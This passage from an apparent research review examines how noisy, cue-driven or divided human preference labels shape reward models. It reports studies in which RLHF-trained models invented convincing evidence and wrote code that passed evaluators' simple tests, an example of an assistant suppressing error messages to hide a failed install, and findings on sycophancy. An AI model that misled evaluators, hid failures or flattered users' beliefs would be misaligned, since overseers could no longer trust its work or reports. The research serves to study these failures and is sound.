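In every row, performance fell more when the share of flipped labels rose from 20% to 40% than when it rose from 0% to 20%. The formula above may explain this, since reaching the same precision takes at least 2.8 times as many labels when 20% are flipped and at least 25 times as many when 40% are. In the worst case, picking the answer the reward model scored highest out of 20 was worse than taking an ordinary answer from the original model. The original labels also contained errors, so the first column does not show performance with perfect labels.

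Flipped labels also did harm in other experiments, but the size of the effect varied. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Gao, Alon and Metzler in which a 10% increase in flipped labels could reduce the win rate by 30%, a much larger effect than in the table. In *CompassDPO* (2026), flipping 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels in a safety dataset worsened the results of every training method compared, and ordinary DPO was highly sensitive to the flips. Researchers have found similar damage from errors in the answer key, rather than in preference labels, in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports measurable losses when 20% to 30% of the data was wrong, and no safe level of noise.

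Developers may not notice the damage if they check only how well a model predicts held-out labels. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) describes an experiment with a different kind of label, one that records which of two preferences is stronger. As the researchers added errors to these labels, the trained models' win rates fell, but accuracy on test comparisons barely changed, and it rose slightly for one version of the method.

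Artificial flips add to errors already in the data. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the human labels that a reward model disputed, 25% of them in a dataset of conversations and 20% in one of summaries. DPO worked better on the altered labels in both cases, which suggests that the reversals corrected more mistakes than they introduced. But, like the filtering of HelpSteer3-Preference, the reversals could also have overruled lone specialists who were right, and an average win rate would not show that.

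Wang and colleagues change the loss to reduce the harm from wrong labels. In the usual loss, the penalty for a label that contradicts the reward model grows with the learned reward gap, but in their version it levels off. If the developers assume a flip rate of 20%, a contradictory label adds at most 1.39 to the loss. With 40% of labels flipped, the method raised the Llama model's win rate on summaries from 69.1% to 77.5%. The method treats every pair as having one correct answer, so it would also discount labels that reflect a genuine difference in values.

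In theory, their loss also works when the flip rate varies from pair to pair, as long as the highest rate is below 50% and developers assume a rate at least that high. A pool of specialists can stay under the 50% limit, because teachers who guess are wrong half the time and any better judge in the pool lowers the average error. The pool will exceed the limit if the same polished wrong answer fools most teachers.

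### The same number of errors in different places

In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) kept the error rate constant and varied which comparisons a single simulated teacher labeled wrongly. Because there was only one teacher, the experiment concerns uneven accuracy across comparisons, not between people. The error rate was 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. In the "uniform" condition, the errors were random. In eight others, they were concentrated on certain pairs, such as clips that looked alike or clips that the current reward model scored nearly equally.

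The main learner was RIME, an algorithm designed to resist noisy labels. It keeps labels that fit the reward model's predictions and reverses those that strongly contradict them. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of scores over five runs at an error rate of 30%.

| Where the errors occur | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere (uniform) | 363 ± 177 | 473 ± 83 | 313 ± 194 |
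| Similar clips | 517 ± 228 | 381 ± 106 | 214 ± 135 |
| Clips the reward model scores alike | 498 ± 130 | 182 ± 114 | 195 ± 118 |
| Both criteria combined | 369 ± 169 | 295 ± 132 | 156 ± 129 |

Concentrated errors did more harm than uniform ones on HalfCheetah and Quadruped but not on Walker. Only the last two HalfCheetah differences in the table are clearly larger than chance. Across all eight concentrated patterns and all four error rates, concentrated errors gave a lower average score than uniform errors in 30 of 32 cases on HalfCheetah, 24 of 32 on Quadruped and 11 of 32 on Walker. These cases are not independent, because the eight patterns at each error rate are compared with the same set of uniform runs.

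Part of the harm may come from RIME's filter, which its designers built for uniform errors. When a teacher is consistently wrong about one kind of clip, the reward model learns the mistake, and the wrong labels can then pass the filter. On HalfCheetah, at least one of three algorithms without such a filter did better than RIME in 94% of cases.

Some of the concentrated errors are also more extreme than ignorance would produce. When Li and colleagues targeted clips that the reward model scored alike, they reversed every label on the affected pairs. A teacher who knew nothing about those clips would still be right half the time. The reversed labels are closer to those of a teacher with a negative β on some comparisons. The affected comparisons also changed as the reward model learned, which a real teacher's weaknesses would not do.

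Errors can also do less harm when they are concentrated. The researchers used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that can interpret images, as the teacher for a pole-balancing task. It was wrong on 45.8% of comparisons, mostly between nearly identical images. Such mistakes barely distort the learned reward, because the two images' rewards are almost equal. The learner scored −201, compared with −2,237 when errors at the same rate were spread uniformly (scores closer to zero are better). Larger versions of the teacher did not show this advantage. With a 32-billion-parameter version that was wrong 7% of the time, the learner scored −158, compared with −22 for uniform errors, though the researchers ran the larger models only once.

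## What do teachers reward when they cannot judge an answer?

Most of the unskilled teachers in the simulations made mistakes at random, as the Boltzmann formula predicts for a teacher with a β near 0. But a real person who knows nothing about drug doses can still see that one answer is longer, sounds more confident, has neater headings or agrees with their existing beliefs. Someone who chooses by such a cue isn't guessing, and other people who lack the same knowledge may follow the same cue.

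Suppose teachers compare two answers that give different doses, and the wrong answer sounds more confident. One teacher in ten is a nurse, who picks the right answer 95% of the time. If the other nine guess at random, 54.5% of labels favour the right answer, and the reward model scores it 0.18 higher than the wrong one. If they instead pick the more confident answer 70% of the time, only 36.5% of labels favour the right answer, and the reward model scores it 0.55 lower. Adding more teachers in the same proportions changes neither result.

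### Confident wording

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether crowdworkers notice errors or respond to style. Some crowdworkers checked 900 texts, mostly written by language models, for ten kinds of error. Others gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they liked. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misstatements of the source material lowered it much less.

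The crowdworkers also let their judgment of one flaw affect their judgment of others. When the researchers mixed in answers written for a different prompt, the crowdworkers correctly marked them as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although neither depends on the prompt.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers looked for errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a sample. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

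| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers | Crowdworkers' rate as a share of researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The researchers found errors in authoritative answers about twice as often as in cautious ones (24.6% versus 12.5%), but crowdworkers found errors in them less than a third as often. The researchers checked only about 60 answers per instruction, so the difference between their two error rates could be due to chance. However, the gap between crowdworkers and researchers was 17 percentage points wider for authoritative answers than for cautious ones, and chance is an unlikely explanation for that difference, which is roughly 2.2 standard errors.

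This experiment did not measure expertise. Hosking and colleagues put "expert" in quotation marks when describing their own checks, and acknowledge that they were not strictly unbiased. They probably caught more errors than the crowdworkers because they were more careful, not because they knew more about the subjects. The instructions told crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, so they may have missed many errors because they put in too little effort. Better pay or more time might fix that, but if the crowdworkers lacked knowledge, different teachers would be needed.

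Teachers may also use formatting as a cue. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) examines votes on Compar:IA, a French site where people compare answers from two language models. Bold type and headers were less strongly associated with winning in longer conversations than in single exchanges. Voters may rely less on appearance when they have seen more of each model, but the paper presents this only as a hypothesis. To test it, researchers would have to add or remove formatting at random while keeping the content the same.

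### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to seek people's approval in unwanted ways, for example by endorsing a false belief. They took 15,000 of the helpfulness comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected from crowd workers and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. They modelled the reward as a weighted sum of these features, as in the earlier example of correctness and style, and fitted it to the crowd workers' choices.

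This simple reward predicted 71.3% of new labels, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. A single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by at most about 6 percentage points, a reward gap of 0.24. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though confident wording was sometimes stronger. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of being preferred.

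The analysis did not measure what the workers knew. They had held the conversations themselves, so a worker who chose the more agreeable answer may have been mistaken, enjoyed the agreement, or been right.

A second experiment removed some of this ambiguity. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that Georgia produces the most peaches of any US state. For each one, a language model wrote a paragraph refuting it and another defending it. The defence was the one a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. Five crowd workers per misconception then chose between the two paragraphs without looking anything up. They usually preferred the refutation, but less often for misconceptions that the language model Claude 2 rated as more plausible.

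The workers judged a stranger's belief, so their mistakes cannot come from wanting to hear agreement with something they had said themselves. A persuasive paragraph was enough to mislead some of them. The researchers treated the workers as non-experts without testing their knowledge, but recorded how often each one chose the refutation. One remedy they suggest is to combine more people's preferences, but this works only for misconceptions where most people prefer the refutation.

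The reward model used to train Claude 2, which had learned partly from human labels, made similar mistakes. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the false paragraph above the refutation 45% of the time. The researchers also instructed a model to defend these misconceptions, sampled 4,096 answers for each, and used the reward model to select the best one. About 75% of the selected answers endorsed the misconception. A perfect judge would have selected such an answer only about 25% of the time, when no truthful one was available.

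Later studies suggest that human preferences contribute less to sycophancy than these results imply. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. The chosen answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate and teachers were therefore right to prefer it. The paper also cites a study by Cheng and colleagues that found sycophancy only slightly more common in chosen than in rejected answers across four datasets.

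*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested open language models at successive stages of training. Most of their sycophancy was present before preference training, which often had little or no effect on it. Sharma and colleagues had also found sycophancy in Claude 2 at the start of reinforcement learning, though some forms increased during training. These results don't show that teachers judge agreement correctly, because a reward model that strongly penalized false agreement should have reduced the existing sycophancy.

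### Judging under a time limit

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes a model's mistakes harder to detect. The researchers compared people's judgements of answers from small language models before and after RLHF. In a reading task, 35 people saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice and argument. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests. Both tasks had known solutions, so the researchers could count the mistakes.

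For the reading task, they trained one model on a reward learned from people who had judged similar arguments without a time limit. They trained another on a reward learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated a hurried evaluator by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests.

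| Task and reward | Change in approval | People's error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of the trained models' work more often, although it was hardly more accurate. The reading models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to follow but passed the evaluators' simple tests. One of its programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

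Lack of effort does not explain the change. In the reading task, people earned twice as much for a correct verdict as for a wrong one. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

In the first row of the table, the error rate after training is above 50%, which is worse than guessing. A teacher with a β of zero or more should not produce such a rate. Part of the excess may come from the scoring, because the researchers counted "not sure" as a rejection even when the answer was correct.

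Wen and colleagues measured the errors of evaluators they had screened for skill, but they list as a limitation that they did not compare more and less skilled people. The screening removed people who performed poorly in a trial, including some who simply agreed with the model. The results therefore apply to fairly competent people with little time, and novices might do worse.

The claim that RLHF caused the change is now disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the original code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. Wen and colleagues had trained models on true correctness and took the improvement as a sign that their code worked, but that test would not reveal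 every fault.

The critics accept the general argument that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people. Their objections concern the training, so they mostly don't affect the findings about how evaluators performed before RLHF. At that stage, people already approved 41% to 47% of wrong answers in the reading task and 30% of wrong programs.

### Teachers who see only part of the work

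A teacher who understands a task perfectly can still reward bad behaviour if the teacher cannot see all of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses a teacher who sees, for example, a log file instead of everything an AI assistant did. The teacher forms a belief about the missing part, uses it to estimate the total reward of each of two behaviours, and chooses between them by applying the Boltzmann formula to the estimates. With unlimited labels, a standard reward model learns how good the behaviour looks to this teacher, which may differ from how good it is.

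Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the trained system with one that does what is truly best. In deceptive inflation, the trained system looks better to the teacher, and the teacher overestimates its reward by more on average. In overjustification, the teacher underestimates the trained system's reward by less, but the true reward is lower because the system sacrificed something to make a good impression. They prove that at least one of these failures must occur when the learned and true rewards favour different behaviour. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the teacher sees.

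One of their examples can show both failures. An assistant has installed graphics drivers and may now try to install CUDA, a software package that requires them. Relative to skipping CUDA, an installation that visibly fails is worth −5, and one whose failure the assistant hides by suppressing error messages is worth −6. After a hidden failure, the log contains nothing about CUDA, just as if the assistant had skipped it.

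If the teacher sees no mention of CUDA and believes with probability p that the assistant hid a failure, the silence looks worth −6p. A hidden failure therefore looks better than a visible one whenever

$$-6p > -5, \quad \text{that is, } p < \tfrac{5}{6}$$

Suppose an attempt to install CUDA is likely enough to succeed that the assistant should try. The learned reward favours trying with error messages suppressed unless the teacher is at least 83% sure that a lack of output means a hidden failure. If the teacher's probability p is 50%, the teacher values a hidden failure at −3 instead of its true value of −6, an overestimate called deceptive inflation.

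Suppose the installation is so likely to fail that the assistant should skip it. A teacher whose suspicion is above 83% will rate silence below a visible failure, even when the assistant has done nothing wrong. The learned reward then favours overjustification, which here means attempting the installation just to avoid suspicion.

These are theoretical results with simulated teachers, so they don't measure human expertise. Lang and colleagues note that a person who doesn't fully understand what they see may also fail to notice a false claim. Expertise could also change p, because an experienced administrator knows that an error can occur without appearing in the log.

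Knowing what the teacher believes can sometimes solve this problem, whereas collecting more labels cannot. In four simulated cases, standard training never produced the best behaviour. A learner given the teacher's beliefs produced it in three, though the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck. The learner failed in the fourth case because several reward functions fitted the labels equally well, and it learned a wrong one. Real developers would also have to find out what each teacher believes, since beliefs can differ from person to person.

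### From a cue to a trained habit

The nurse example shows how a cue could spread from labels to a trained system. When two answers are equally accurate but one sounds more confident, the nurse is equally likely to pick either, and the other nine teachers pick the confident one 70% of the time. The confident answer therefore wins 68% of the labels, and the reward model gives it 0.75 more reward. With the penalty strength τ at 1, reinforcement learning then multiplies the odds of confident phrasing by 2.1. If the reward model applies the same bonus to all answers, the system will sound more confident even on subjects its teachers understand.

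None of these studies compared how much specialists and non-specialists relied on cues when judging the same answers, so it is only an inference that a lack of knowledge causes the reliance. A direct test would have nurses and programmers judge answers to the same questions about drug doses and databases, and randomly vary how confidently the answers are worded.

Evidence for the last step, in which the system produces more of the cue, is also limited. Hosking and colleagues found that answers from Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models' answers of similar rated quality. They call the result preliminary because the models differed in other ways. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Singhal and colleagues, in which a model trained on a reward learned from votes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange wrote longer but worse answers.

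Cues can also improve labels. If the right dose appears in the more confident answer, teachers who follow confidence raise the share of correct labels from 54.5% to 72.5%. Following the cue is better than guessing whenever the confident answer is right more than half the time. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers preferred longer answers until repetition became a problem; a fuller answer is often more useful. The researchers also counted fewer factual errors in answers written in complex language than in simple language (18.6% compared with 25.0%), though a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

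However, training can make a cue useless. Once a model phrases every answer confidently, confidence no longer helps anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

Developers can correct for a cue they can measure, such as confidence, length or formatting. They can fit a weight for it alongside the other qualities, then ignore that weight when scoring answers. In the nurse example, the fitted weights are about 0.2 for the right dose and 0.76 for confidence. Without the confidence weight, the right answer scores about 0.2 higher however confident either answer sounds. The gap would be about the same if the other nine teachers had guessed, whereas the nurse's labels alone would produce a gap of 3. The correction stops confidence from reversing the ranking, but the gap stays small because most of the teachers didn't know the right dose.

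Sharma and colleagues tried a different correction. They added a request for truthfulness to the start of the conversation before the reward model scored an answer. The model then selected less sycophantic answers than it did without the request, but they were still much less truthful than those a perfect judge would have chosen.

Both corrections require developers to know which cue is misleading their teachers. This is easy when the cue is length, which a program can count, but much harder when it is invented evidence that reads like a real quotation.

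## Can differences in expertise be told apart from differences in values?

Suppose 70% of teachers choose answer A over answer B. They may all want the same thing and each pick the better answer, A, 70% of the time. Or they may have fixed, opposed tastes, so that 70% always choose A and 30% always choose B. In both cases, two randomly chosen teachers agree 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, so neither the split nor the agreement rate distinguishes the two explanations.

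Asking each teacher the same question twice can help distinguish random error from fixed tastes. Teachers who err at random repeat their choice 58% of the time, while teachers with fixed tastes always repeat it. If ten teachers all repeated their choices, random error would be an unlikely explanation, since it would produce that result only 0.4% of the time. The test works only if the teachers have forgotten their first answers.

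Most groups fall somewhere between these extremes. If p is a teacher's probability of choosing A, and Var(p) is the variance of p across teachers, then

$$\text{self-agreement} - \text{agreement between teachers} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

The difference is zero in the first case and 42 percentage points in the second. In the offensive-language task described earlier, crowd workers agreed with themselves 74.4% of the time and with each other 68.3% of the time. Workers therefore disagreed with each other 31.7% of the time. Inconsistency within each person can account for about four-fifths of that disagreement, and lasting differences between people account for the other 6.1 percentage points.

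### A mistake can be as steady as a taste

Those lasting differences can come from expertise rather than values. The nurse from the previous section picks the right drug dose 95% of the time, while her nine colleagues, who follow confident wording, pick it 30% of the time. In a large pool with this mix, self-agreement would exceed agreement between teachers by 7.6 percentage points, even though everyone wants the right dose.

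A teacher with a settled misconception will give the same answer each time, and so will a teacher with a different taste. To tell the two apart, researchers need to ask questions with known answers, or ask teachers to judge again after seeing the relevant facts. The table shows what each explanation predicts for a teacher who disagrees with the majority.

| Reason for disagreeing | Choice on a second asking | Choice after seeing the facts | Accuracy on similar questions with known answers |
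|---|---|---|---|
| A slip | Usually changes | Usually changes | High |
| Guessing | Changes half the time | Moves to the correct answer | About 50% |
| A settled misconception | Stays the same | Moves to the correct answer | Can be below 50% |
| Different values | Stays the same | Stays the same | High |
| Knowledge the majority lacks | Stays the same | Stays the same | High |

The last two rows are identical, so testing only the dissenters cannot distinguish a specialist from someone with different values. Showing the majority the facts and asking them to judge again helps tell the two apart, because they should change their minds if the dissenter is a specialist.

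The test with facts has weaknesses too. Some people will defer to whoever supplies the facts, and others will defend their first choice. Teachers may also understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass a consistency test without answering the question the developer intended. That person needs clearer instructions, but their disagreement would count as one of values in the table.

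### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the question

A learner would still need outside information even with more observations of the same kind. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat behaviour as the result of two unknowns. The reward function R describes what a person wants, and the planner p, which includes all the person's biases, turns those wants into actions. The learner observes only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

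Any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the observed behaviour. The simplest such planner ignores the reward and always acts as the person did. A learner could therefore know exactly what someone would do in every situation and still have no evidence about what they want. Whatever the learner then does on the person's behalf, its loss under some possible reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

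Scientists often deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and find that some of the simplest explanations are absurd. Three of these are that the person wants nothing and acts from fixed habit, that the person is perfectly rational and wants exactly what they do, and that the person wants the opposite and always chooses the worst action. Even if a learner found the true planner and reward, reversing both would give an explanation of about the same length that fits equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the true explanation is much longer than the absurd ones because it has to specify each bias and its strength.

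Their poker example shows how the same act can come from opposite goals. Alice has a strong hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards. Bob has played very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and believe, based on the odds, that Bob probably doesn't have those cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and take his confidence as a sign that he does have them.

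Armstrong and Mindermann note that, in practice, we could watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand. This is the test with facts from the table, and it assumes that a person who knows the cards will act on what she wants. We cannot prove this from her behaviour. They call this kind of assumption normative because it states what counts as roughly rational behaviour or which goals are plausible.

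Reward learning already depends on several such assumptions. Using the Boltzmann formula with a positive β rules out the reversed explanation, but it means that a consistent mistake is learned as a preference. A developer can instead assume that teachers want the correct answer on a set of questions with known answers, use those questions to learn how the teachers err, and assume that they err in the same way elsewhere. Or the developer can assume a particular bias, such as short-sightedness. *Human irrationality* shows in simulations how much assuming the correct bias can help.

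The theorem covers a learner that assumes nothing beyond simplicity, so it does not show that modest assumptions fail. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, will be sufficient. But a developer who interprets a 70/30 split in the labels as error, or as a difference in values, is relying on an assumption that did not come from the labels.

### What ordinary training does with hidden reasons

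*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. This includes a teacher's values, knowledge and momentary errors, as well as differences in the instructions.

In their main example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. If information about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, is worth −1 to the 80% of customers who don't need it and +10 to the 20% who do, its average value is +1.2. But 80% of the labels favour answers without it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

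The Borda count result described earlier comes from their main theorem. Under that result, ordinary training ranks outputs by how often teachers prefer them to the alternatives. Suppose 60% of teachers rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against the other two | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
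| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

The reward model ranks B first, although 60% of teachers prefer A to both B and C. Without C in the dataset, it would rank A first. Shirali and colleagues also found in survey data that the ranking depends on which alternatives are included.

Whether B should win depends on why the teachers disagree. If they have different tastes, B is a reasonable compromise, since everyone ranks it first or second. If A contains an error that only the 40% recognize, B is the right choice, but it wins only because C is in the dataset. If the 40% have a misconception about A, the reward model has learned to score B above a better answer.

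Borda count also gives teachers a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% falsely label C as better than B, their favourite, A, wins with 60%, ahead of C with 50% and B with 40%. A developer might conclude from these labels that the teachers were poor judges of C.

### Learning a spread instead of a single score

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each output a distribution of scores instead of a single number. In one version, the distribution has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that a teacher prefers A is

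$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large σ means that an output's value depends heavily on hidden context. Across a whole dataset, the researchers calculate r², the share of variation in scores that comes from the outputs themselves.

They tested the method on Anthropic's comparisons from 2022. In some of these, people had chosen the more helpful answer, and in others the less harmful one. The r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two together, so the method detected the mixture without data on which instruction applied to which label.

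The spread can also make a reward model more cautious. The researchers tested this with jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on the combined labels scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. A second version of the distributional model did so for 32.1% when it used average scores, but for only 13.4% when it scored each answer by the lowest 1% of its distribution. With the latter method, its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

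A wide spread could mean that teachers want different things or that only some of them understand the answer, and we can't tell which from the spread alone. In the second case, the remedy that worked against jailbreaks could do harm, because it would also penalize a correct answer that only nurses recognize as correct.

A single pair of outputs also cannot determine the spread. A 70/30 split only fixes the fraction inside Φ at 0.52. The gap between the means could be 0.52 with a combined spread of 1, or 1 with a combined spread of 1.9. The model has to tell these cases apart from patterns across many pairs.

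### What divides teachers in real datasets

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They developed ten categories of causes from 100 pairs in each dataset that annotators disagreed on, and three of the researchers then classified 50 more from each. A disagreement could have several causes, so the percentages overlap.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
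|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. The table only partly supports this, because it classifies visible differences between answers, which are not always the teachers' reasons for choosing. A teacher who can't check an answer may choose the longer one, and the pair would then count as a disagreement about length. A teacher may also choose a simpler explanation out of taste or because they didn't understand the technical one.

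Whoever classifies the disagreements can also miss errors in the answers. In one HelpSteer2 example, someone asked for an efficient way to find a generator of a group in number theory. One answer recommended Pollard's rho algorithm, which factors numbers, and the other recommended the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds primes. A person who doesn't know the relevant mathematics might attribute a disagreement over these answers to style.

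Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on the two datasets, using either the majority choice for each pair or every individual label. The table shows the average probability that the reward model gave to the answer it rated higher.

| Teachers' views of the pair | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a preference | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
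| Mostly called it a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Divided | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Strong preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

In MultiPref, the model trained on majority choices was as confident about divided pairs as about agreed ones. Training on all the labels made it less confident about both, but its confidence still hardly differed between them. High confidence about divided pairs is a fault if teachers divide over values, because the trained system will then serve one side as if everybody had agreed. If they divide because some of them missed an error, and the majority is right, developers should want a confident score.

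Distributional models were somewhat better at recognizing divided pairs. Given one divided and one agreed pair, the standard models identified the divided one 44% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The method of Siththaranjan and colleagues did so 55% to 57% of the time, but it predicted individual labels much less accurately than the standard models. Zhang and colleagues' own version, which also uses ties and the strength of each preference, reached 62% on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2 without losing accuracy. These rates are modest, and they measure only how well the models detect disagreement among teachers, not how well they identify its cause.

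### When the experts themselves disagree

If people disagreed only out of ignorance, specialists should mostly agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 answers that four language models gave to invented messages about mental health. They used the same instructions and scored each answer on eight factors of safety and quality.

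The psychiatrists agreed poorly with one another. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly, was between 0.09 and 0.30, below the 0.40 that researchers often treat as the minimum. They disagreed most about answers on suicide and self-harm and least about answers on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Some of the differences were consistent, with one psychiatrist's scores up to 1.69 points away from another's on a five-point scale.

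In interviews, each psychiatrist explained their ratings with a different clinical philosophy. One put safety first, another prioritized keeping the person engaged, and the third stressed cultural background. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is about values and that neither more raters nor better measurement would resolve it. An average of the psychiatrists' scores would match none of the three philosophies.

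The interviews are good evidence that the ratings weren't careless, but a coherent philosophy can still rest on a mistaken belief. Psychiatrists who disagree about how directive a chatbot should be with a suicidal person may differ over values (how much risk is acceptable), facts (which answer makes suicide less likely), or both. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide risk only slightly better than chance, so perhaps nobody knows enough to settle the factual question.

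With three raters, one person's habits can have a large effect on the numbers, though a psychiatrist who simply scores more harshly could still give the same preference labels as the others. The intraclass correlation also falls when the answers are similar in quality, because raters have less real variation to agree about.

Experts may agree more on narrower questions. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 examples of emotional support from language models on three qualities. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 for "Soothe", 0.69 for "Reframe" and 0.40 for "Endorse". With so few examples, the margins of error are wide enough that those for the highest and lowest figures overlap.

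The HealthBench physicians provide a larger sample but no clear answer. Borgohain and Mariathas had language models sort the grading criteria into factual, procedural and normative ones. Normative criteria require a judgement about what ought to happen. Physicians disagreed more on criteria that more of the models classed as normative, as we would expect if differences in values contributed to disagreement. But how many models classed a criterion as normative, together with the lengths of the criterion and the answer, explained only about 1% of the variation in disagreement, and the models agreed only moderately on which criteria were normative.

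Repeated verdicts would show how much of the unexplained variation comes from lasting differences between physicians and how much from passing ones, but HealthBench has only one verdict per physician on each case.

### Reduce disagreement or preserve it?

The case for reducing disagreement is strongest where a question has a correct answer or teachers lack information. If a nurse and a layperson disagree about a dose, preserving both views keeps a dangerous error in the training signal. Physicians also disagreed more when context was missing, and Borgohain and Mariathas recommend providing it. This doesn't overrule any physician, because each still decides what a good answer is.

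The usual methods, which take the majority choice or discard pairs on which teachers disagree, remove a minority view whatever its cause. In the Pell Grant example, the low-income students are the best judges of what they need, so a developer who treated their labels as noise would discard the most valuable information in the dataset. Jafari and colleagues therefore recommend methods that preserve expert disagreement and learn from it.

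In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) proposes making the choice between competing views explicit. A learner builds a separate reward model for each teacher as a weighted sum of a few shared components. A "jury" of these models then ranks several candidate answers, and a published voting rule picks the winner. People can inspect and challenge this rule, whereas ordinary training applies a rule that nobody chose, Borda count. In a small demonstration with simulated people from different centuries, changing the jury's members or the voting rule could substantially change the outcome.

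In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, the result depends on the voting rule. Borda count chooses B, but instant-runoff voting, Freedman's main rule, chooses A because 60% of teachers rank it first. That result is defensible if those teachers simply prefer A. But if A contains an error that only the other 40% can recognize, instant-runoff voting still chooses A.

Freedman's method doesn't measure skill separately. It assumes β = 1 for every teacher, so a teacher's misconception enters their personal reward model as if it were a value. Each juror then submits a ranking, which doesn't show how reliable the underlying labels were, and a model learned from guesses counts as much in the vote as one learned from an expert. Developers could reduce this problem by correcting factual mistakes first, then voting only on questions where teachers still disagree after seeing the same evidence.

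## Can a learner estimate who is reliable on which subtask and weight their labels?

A learner that knew how often each teacher was right could settle conflicting labels better than a majority vote does. Suppose that teachers err independently and that either output is equally likely to be the better one before anyone votes. A teacher who is right with probability p then adds this amount to the log odds of the output they choose:

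$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

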